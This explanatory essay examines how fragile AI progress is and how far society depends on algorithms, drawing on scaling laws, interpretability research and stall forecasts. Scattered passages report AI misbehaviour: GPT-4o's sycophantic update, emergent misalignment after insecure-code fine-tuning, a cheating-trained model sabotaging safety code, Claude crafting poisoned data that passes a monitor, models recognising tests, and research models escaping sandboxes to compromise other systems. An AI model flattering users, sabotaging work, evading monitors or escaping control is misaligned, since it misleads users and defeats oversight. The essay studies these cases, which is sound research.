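# The fragility of AI progress and society's dependence on algorithmic steering

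## What fragile progress, algorithmic steering and dependence mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a computer program. Most of today's AI comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers fit a stock of examples, instead of following steps spelled out by developers. Banks, employers, landlords, public offices and media companies have handed many routine choices to algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out. Some of these algorithms are AI, while others are arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand.

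One worry is that AI progress is fragile because it rests on systems nobody fully understands and on inputs that could fail. Another is that algorithms increasingly decide what people see, pay and receive, until society cannot do without them. These worries overlap wherever people already rely on the software, because a collapse of AI would do harm there, even if those who fear rule by algorithm might otherwise welcome it. How often the worries overlap depends on what "fragile", "steering" and "dependence" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

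### Three ways for AI progress to be fragile

AI systems may be brittle, meaning that they fail on inputs or in conditions only slightly different from those on which developers trained or tested them, or opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot explain or predict what they do. The growth of their abilities may stall, meaning that it slows markedly and for a long time. The supply of AI systems may also stop, for example when a government bans a sale, a company withdraws a product or goes bankrupt, or chips or electricity run short. Any one of these three problems can occur without the other two.

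During the Netflix Prize, a 2000s contest for better film recommendations, the programs rapidly became more accurate but also harder to understand. Chris Volinsky, who admitted that his team's program had become a black box, later told a writer for Eurozine that the final solution combined more than 800 models and that there was "no way to comprehend that fully". A company that owns such a program can still run it for as long as it likes.

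Tic-tac-toe is an example of progress that has stalled without the other troubles. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished it from chess and checkers because it has so few moves that a player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence. A program built on that complete theory has nothing left to improve. It is also completely predictable, and a student could rewrite it in an afternoon if every copy vanished. A whole field of technology could likewise stop advancing while remaining useful and plentiful.

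Finally, a cut-off can affect a system that has neither fault. A translation model might work reliably, and its makers might understand it well and improve it with every release. But if it runs only on one company's servers, its foreign customers lose access on the day a ministry forbids its export.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. A model's bizarre mistake does not show that progress is about to stop, and a slow year in the laboratories has no bearing on whether a hospital will keep its access. The claims can be connected, since a lasting shortage of chips would both restrict supply and slow research, but anyone who relies on such a connection has to show that it exists.

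### Hand-written rules and learned models

An example from the Eurozine writer shows how a machine-learning model differs from a rule. In 2008 the writer, an occasional programmer, wrote code to stop a Twitter bot from following spammers. The code checked such things as whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of the 20 was a reply, and whether the account's description included words like "free" or "bargain". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and classed any account with three or more points as a spammer. Anyone who reads the code can see why a given account failed. A machine-learning version may start from the same features, but no person decides how much each should weigh. The computer tries a set of weights, compares its results with accounts whose status people already know, adjusts the weights and tries again, until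 it makes few enough errors to be used on unknown accounts. In the largest current models, developers do not even choose the features, and there are many billions of weights. A programmer can change a rule by editing a line, but to change a model developers usually have to train it further and then check what else has shifted.

A readable rule can still be brittle. A spammer who cuts the links from 18 tweets in 20 to 17 changes one answer from yes to no and loses two points, which is enough to bring an account with a score of three or four below the threshold. A program written by hand can also become one that nobody understands. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how teams built gigantic programs over many years, and how most of the programmers had left by the time the program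 came into use. From then on, no single person or small group understood how it worked. He concluded that organisations were making decisions by rules that no one knew explicitly, and that the rules had become immune to change because any substantial alteration was likely to break the whole program. He repeated the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1980s he gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, which is about a fifth as long as the average iPhone app of 2013.

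Weizenbaum based his argument on cases, several of them military systems closed to outsiders, and measured nothing. He was surely right that size and staff turnover can defeat understanding, but the implications for safety are less clear. Aircraft makers have used electronic flight controls since the 1960s, and as Eurozine recounts, they duplicate the critical systems two, three or even four times, with different software from separate teams, so that two matching results can overrule a third. This works without anyone understanding the whole system. Opacity is a reason for testing and backup systems, but it does not by itself prove that a system is unreliable. It does more damage where no one can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A weather forecast is easy to check the next day, but a film recommendation is harder to check because it may shape the taste it was supposed to predict.

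### Degrees of steering

Algorithmic steering means that software ranks, prices, selects or allocates, and its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. What happens when no one involved acts shows the degree of steering.

*Advice* has almost no effect until a person acts on it. When a streaming service suggests a film, nothing plays until the viewer picks one. Advice still belongs on the scale because the ranking has already determined which of several thousand titles fill the first screen. A *default* stands until a person undoes it. An email filter moves a message to the junk folder, where it stays unless the recipient goes looking for it. A *decision without review* takes effect before anyone checks it. Payment software refuses a card at the supermarket till, and the customer puts the groceries back before any bank employee has looked at the case.

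John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows a similar scale from the debate on military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", algorithms pick people for an audit only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", the system sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses on its own, and officials choose whether to act on them. With humans "out of the loop", the whole process is automated. Danaher notes that if the system relies on factors too complex for a person to follow, the human in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess it. The scale therefore doesn't show whether an official with a formal right to reject an output also has an *override*, the practical power to do so.

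Speed can make an override as useless as complexity can. Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand a machine, understanding takes time, and their criticism may have no effect until long after it is needed, just as a driver may hit a wall before the brake responds. He compared the situation to ataxia, an illness in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because no signals report the position of the limbs. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who do not know that they should press it. Slow machines can cause the same problem. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Where people regularly learn of trouble only after the damage is done, a default is in practice a decision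 without review, even if the rules provide for review.

The word "algocracy" in Danaher's title comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who studied people in India working online for American corporations and found that software held the work together with no manager in the room. Prices structure and constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy, though the three overlap in real organisations. Danaher applies the term to public decisions and uses it neutrally, without suggesting that computers are seizing power. He thinks the threat comes from algorithms that work well. If a public procedure earns its authority by reaching good outcomes, and algorithms reach them more reliably than officials or voters, there is a case for handing decisions to algorithms. That case gets stronger as the algorithms improve, while citizens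 have less and less chance to take part in the decisions or understand them.

How much this matters depends largely on whether taking part in decisions has value in itself. Someone who judges procedures only by their results has little reason to object to an opaque system that produces good ones. Danaher thinks both the results and the procedure matter, so he sees a real loss even when the algorithm is right. He separates this concern from the more familiar complaint about hidden data collection, which is about privacy and would remain even if every algorithm were easy to understand. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment thesis extend the concern from the state to the economy and culture, where they expect people to lose influence step by step.

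### Dependence and the removal test

A society depends on a system if, without it, people could not maintain the function it served at a tolerable quality until a replacement was ready. We can test this by removing the system, at least in thought, and asking what stops, how soon that causes harm, what can replace the system, and how long recovery takes.

Suppose that satellite navigation fails. Drivers lose their directions, and mobile networks, power companies and stock exchanges lose the exact time signal they set their clocks by. The harm arrives at different speeds. A commuter on the usual road notices nothing, a courier in a strange town is in trouble within a few turns, and a phone network with good clocks of its own can keep running for hours or days before its stations drift out of sync.

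The possible replacements depend on what has failed. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China each run their own navigation satellites, and most recent phones can use several of these systems, so users might barely notice the loss of one. A jammer can drown out the signals from all of them at once for everyone nearby. Drivers then have road signs and any paper maps they still carry, while airliners can use inertial sensors and radio beacons on the ground. Recovery takes minutes once the police have found the jammer, but years if somebody has to build and launch new satellites. During those years, what matters is how soon couriers get maps and networks get better clocks.

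Dependence on satellite navigation therefore varies by user. The commuter does not depend on it, the courier does for a while, and a network without its own clock copes badly when it is lost. The test also requires choosing what to remove. Removing one supplier is a much milder test than removing every system of the kind, and the difference is a matter of *substitutability*, how easily another system, or people, could take over.

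Dependence differs from heavy use. Millions of people may follow film recommendations every evening, but if these disappeared they would scroll through a list or ask a friend. Conversely, a plant can depend completely on a safety system that hardly ever acts. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that some failures in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor develop within seconds, before an operator can work out what is going on. She concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and that nobody should build it if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People can also depend on systems they dislike. Weizenbaum remarked that no one liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but no one could get rid of them because too many people had come to depend on them.

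The removal test has to start from present staff, habits and equipment. People delivered parcels and landed aircraft before there were satellites, but that does not show they could do so without satellites now. In a passage from his 1976 book, reprinted in the memorial essay *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum wrote that the computer had not been a precondition for the survival of post-war society. Government and business embraced it, and it then became essential to the form of society it had helped to shape. Once people have rebuilt an institution around a machine, they cannot remove the machine without wrecking the institution. The old way of working counts as a *fallback* only if somebody has kept it ready.

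People are often the proposed fallback, and Bainbridge gives the classic reasons for doubting that this will work. She studied the control rooms of process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators' skills also decay without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in as few moves as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Yet operators are called to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual and fresh knowledge of the state of the plant. Operators in manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes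 before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Monitoring an automated system does not keep people ready to take over from it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated observers cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) returned to her list of ironies and used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to see where they persisted. More recently, researchers have looked for the same loss of skill, known as *deskilling*, among doctors and students who use AI.

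Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers rejected that idea. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Plants with the fewest breakdowns might need to spend the most on training, since their operators would get the least practice on the job.

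## What developers cannot explain or predict about their models

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial, *A narrowing window to understand AI*, by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne. They argue that people can still keep AI intelligible, but that three trends are making this harder. AI systems increasingly evaluate and build other AI systems. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, increasingly communicate with each other. And models are coming to understand people better than people understand them. They warn, in a passage quoted in the essay *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), that without a sustained effort people could end up relying on AI that they do not understand well enough and cannot steer.

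The editorial is an argument rather than a study, but recent research bears on each trend. Developers now use "judge models" to grade other models' answers against written rules, and Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent these judges are in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one case, an AI had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but cleared the answer when given the whole rulebook. Every model they tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, and the judges' errors were almost always on the lenient side.

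Anthropic has also let AI agents carry out alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. It reported that the agents' best method scored higher on safety tests than ideas from experienced researchers. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the company cautioned that such tests are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that the training may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

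There is less evidence on the other two trends. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes an experiment in which organisations of AI agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent running the same model. A developer who had tested only the single agent would have missed this. As for models understanding people, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a model's internal states can hold guesses about a user's gender or occupation, drawn from the context. Such guesses fall far short of understanding people better than they understand the model, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure which understands the other better.

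### What scaling laws forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge stock of text, and developers can forecast rather well how a new model will score at this task. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would score 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

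In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more computing power on training, provided they divide it sensibly between a larger model and more text:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the average error, C is the amount of computation, and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. An error of 3.0 would therefore fall to 2.67 with ten times the computation and to 2.38 with a hundred times. The exponent varies with the data and the training method, and later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of language that no model could predict. OpenAI used such a version for GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation,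 and the curve accurately forecast GPT-4's final error.

Forecasting what a model with that error can do is much harder. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives the example of hindsight neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 did very well.

Developers can infer little about a model's abilities from its error, as figures from OpenAI show. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published its models' errors on text kept out of their training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, while a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics.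 Reversing the logarithm gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the right token, which was about 37%, 40% and 47%. The model that began answering open questions was therefore only about ten percentage points above GPT-3.5 on this measure. Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which error. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

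*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that these scores cover only the initial training on text, and that models which split text into tokens differently get different scores. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. As Raschka notes, the chart also plots error against dates, whereas a scaling law relates error to computing power. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Given these limits, the finding does not refute the scaling laws, but anyone who had simply extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong.

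### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Scaling laws do not predict how a model treats its users, which depends heavily on later training. During this training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward signals for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

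OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

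Before release, OpenAI had tested the update on its standard question sets, which covered mathematics, coding and personality among other things, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured flattery, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with the rest, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

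The A/B test was unlikely to detect the problem because it measured approval, as did the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery was bound to do well on the test. More users or a longer trial would have measured approval more precisely but would not have helped detect the flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI concluded that bad behaviour should block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression, that it needed a test for flattery, and that no update is too small to announce. It also admitted that its tests would not catch everything. The failure was mild because the company still had an intact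 older version to restore. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but it came after the failure, from people who had approved every part of the update.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas that the training never covered. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they briefly trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways no developer intended, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was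 about 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports, for example, that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

The comparison groups make the result hard to dismiss. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of supplying insecure code, not just on the code itself. But most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still ordinary, so Astral Codex Ten goes too far in saying that the AI became immoral in general.

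Other researchers have since reproduced and partly explained the effect. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under a range of training conditions, including reward-based training of models that reason step by step. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers had it work on a real safety-research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce general misbehaviour because such misbehaviour fits the training examples better and survives disturbances better than misbehaviour confined to the trained area. A model can learn the narrow version, but the researchers had to add a penalty to the training to get it.

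The bad habits a model learns in training only sometimes spread to its other behavior, which makes them hard to plan for. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst exercises they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated eagerly on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the normal model did. It helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. Remedies can also look more effective than they are. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that three methods suppressed emergent misalignment on the standard test, but that it came back when a prompt resembled the original training.

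Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with the results of Betley's and Qi's teams, this suggests that developers cannot reliably predict how widely a trained behaviour will generalize, and find out by testing the model after training.

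Developers also cannot infer from harmless-looking training data that a model trained on it will be harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small model misaligned and still pass an automatic monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. After enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers made the task easier by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and they never deployed the resulting models.

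### What interpretability can now show

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by looking inside it. They can see every number in the network, but they do not know what the numbers mean. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hopes rose in 2023, when researchers found combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to stand for particular concepts. By 2025 much of that hope had gone. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awestruck. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team then gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

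The practical work has produced useful tools, the simplest of which is the linear probe. Researchers record a network's activity while it processes many texts about a concept, and average the recordings into a direction. They then measure how closely new activity matches that direction. Anthropic built a probe for the concept of being in a test and detected it in its Claude Mythos model in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the DeepMind team's change of course, shows why developers check for this. It describes an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored a perfect 0% on tests for misalignment but turned out to have recognised that they were tests.

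Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a more ambitious tool that translates a model's internal states into English. One copy of the model turns a state into a written description, a second copy turns the description back into a state, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed state is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it in anything it wrote. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked the findings with other methods.

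In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revived the older ambition. He estimated that about 90% of what he called neuron poles in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance that enthusiasts have oversold, partly because earlier, much lower figures did not measure the same thing. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also far from knowing why a model gave a certain answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as safety tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than software trained on labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in a model.

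These tools are most useful when somebody already suspects something and knows roughly where to look. None of them can yet certify that a model has no unwanted behaviors. The need for them is also growing, because an easier source of evidence is becoming less available. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read it, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

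### The comparison with medicines

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called developers' lack of understanding of their own models "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A common reply is that doctors long used drugs they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it works until 1971. Doctors were right to prescribe it in the meantime, so the reply is sound at least in showing that people can have good reason to trust something they cannot explain.

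Clinical trials provide evidence that a modern drug works, even when its mechanism is unknown. Researchers settle on a compound, a dose and an outcome to measure, then randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody has thought of, so the drug very probably caused any large difference in outcome. A regulator outside the company examines the results, and the manufacturer then sells the same molecule that it tested.

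AI companies can randomise too, and OpenAI's A/B test was in form a small trial. But it did not measure any outcome that reflected users' interests, such as whether the advice they received was good. AI companies also keep changing their products. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Evidence about one version carries over to the next only if the changes between them are harmless, and developers have trouble predicting whether they are.

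Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes tell a trial from ordinary use, though it does not always behave better in the trial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use, so test scores were still informative. But OpenAI also says that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

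Outside scrutiny is also weak. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, another article in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that no outsider could have discovered or verified it.

Some researchers see frequent releases as a strength. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step and learn from mistakes. The GPT-4o episode supports them, since OpenAI spotted the fault and reversed it within days. But this approach works only when people can notice failures quickly and undo them. A missed diagnosis may be harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious to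 millions of people, because it can look like bad luck.

An older and much simpler program shows how long such a failure can go unnoticed. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them a tool that estimated every 15 minutes how likely a patient was to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool used a statistical formula that Epic had fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it despite little independent evidence of how well it worked. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and published the result in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

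Wong's team measured how often the tool gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the team found 63%, and chance would give 50%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. On those scores the tool did no better than chance, or close to it, which means that part of its apparent accuracy had come from the doctors.

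Epic revised the tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The earlier formula was far simpler than any language model, and it stayed the same long enough for outsiders to study it. Wong's data ended in October 2019, and the paper appeared 20 months later. A chatbot updated as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year would have gone through about eight major updates in those 20 months.

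## Forecasts that AI progress would stall, and the record so far

Critics have repeatedly predicted that new AI models would soon stop being much better than old ones. They had some reason to distrust the industry's promises. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better within five years, but radiologists were still reading scans in 2022.

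The sceptics also gave reasons why progress would slow. These are worth checking separately, because a forecast can fail when developers find a way around a real obstacle.

### The wall of 2022

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, opened his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) with Hinton's forecast. He argued that deep learning recognises patterns, so it handles cases that resemble its training examples but fails on unusual ones. One of his examples was a Tesla that did not recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign. In another, OpenAI's GPT-3 continued a story about someone who stirs a spoonful of grape juice into cranberry juice, and wrote that the person drank it and died.

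He thought more data and computing power would not fix this. The scaling laws described how well models predict words, which he considered a poor guide to comprehension, and they were observed patterns that might not last. He cited early signs that scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of variables and rules that ordinary software runs on. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

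Marcus named no date or test score that would prove him wrong. If the title meant that AI's abilities would soon stop growing, it was wrong, since later models were more capable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus replied that the earlier essay had been about the limits of pure scaling, and that much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code. The earlier essay did recommend hybrids and counted the Go-playing program AlphaGo among them, which supports his reading. But the claim is hard to test now that the leading developers combine larger models with new training methods and tools. A test would require running several generations of models without tools and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

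### Larger training runs in late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported trouble with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Bloomberg reported, in an article reprinted by TechCentral, that OpenAI's new model Orion had missed its target and did badly on coding questions it had not trained on, that Google's next Gemini was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved less than its size and cost warranted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

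The usual explanation was a shortage of good training text. Developers had already used most of what was easy to get, and insiders blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to learn from. Models can write more training text, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had trained Orion partly on such text, but making it varied and accurate is harder. If nothing else changed, companies would spend increasing amounts on shrinking gains. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) concluded that the era of exponential growth might be ending.

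*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, objected that pre-training is only one part of development. Developers had already begun to train models to reason step by step and to let them spend more computation on a hard question before answering. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds during a hand had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

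The new approach worked on more than poker. Between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that such improvements had come largely without bigger training runs.

The insiders of 2024 were probably right that pre-training results were disappointing, but commentators were wrong to infer that AI as a whole was slowing down. Even the trouble with pre-training seems to have been temporary, since Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that prediction errors fell much faster from early 2026.

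### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD. Within hours people were posting its silly mistakes, and thousands signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. In his New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled.

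In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post about the article, Newport attributed the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training. He wrote that when pre-training faltered, companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to souping up a car instead of building a more powerful one. He therefore expected better products and higher scores on some tests, but no more large leaps.

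Marcus, in *GPT-5*, blamed models' old difficulty with unusual cases. A new Arizona State University study had found that step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in the training data, and he said this explained why every company's attempt at a GPT-5 had fallen short. The study used small models trained from scratch, so it was weaker evidence about GPT-5 than he suggested. He also defined hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." AI could fit that description while improving very fast, so this is a much weaker claim than saying that progress has stalled.

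Some of the disappointment was due to timing. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, whereas Marcus compared GPT-5 with Grok 4, a rival model released one month earlier. When companies release models more often, each step looks smaller, even if the total gain over a year is larger.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has a scale that covers many models. It introduced the scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have each model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

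p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of tasks by the time a person needs for them, and a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

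METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a roughly one in four chance that GPT-5 would complete a task that takes a person eight hours. The 50% horizon had been 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and the 210 days over the longer record. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August, and noted that no model, including GPT-5, had made a very large jump.

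The trend continued after GPT-5. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours, almost ten times GPT-5's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, although the set of tasks has changed.

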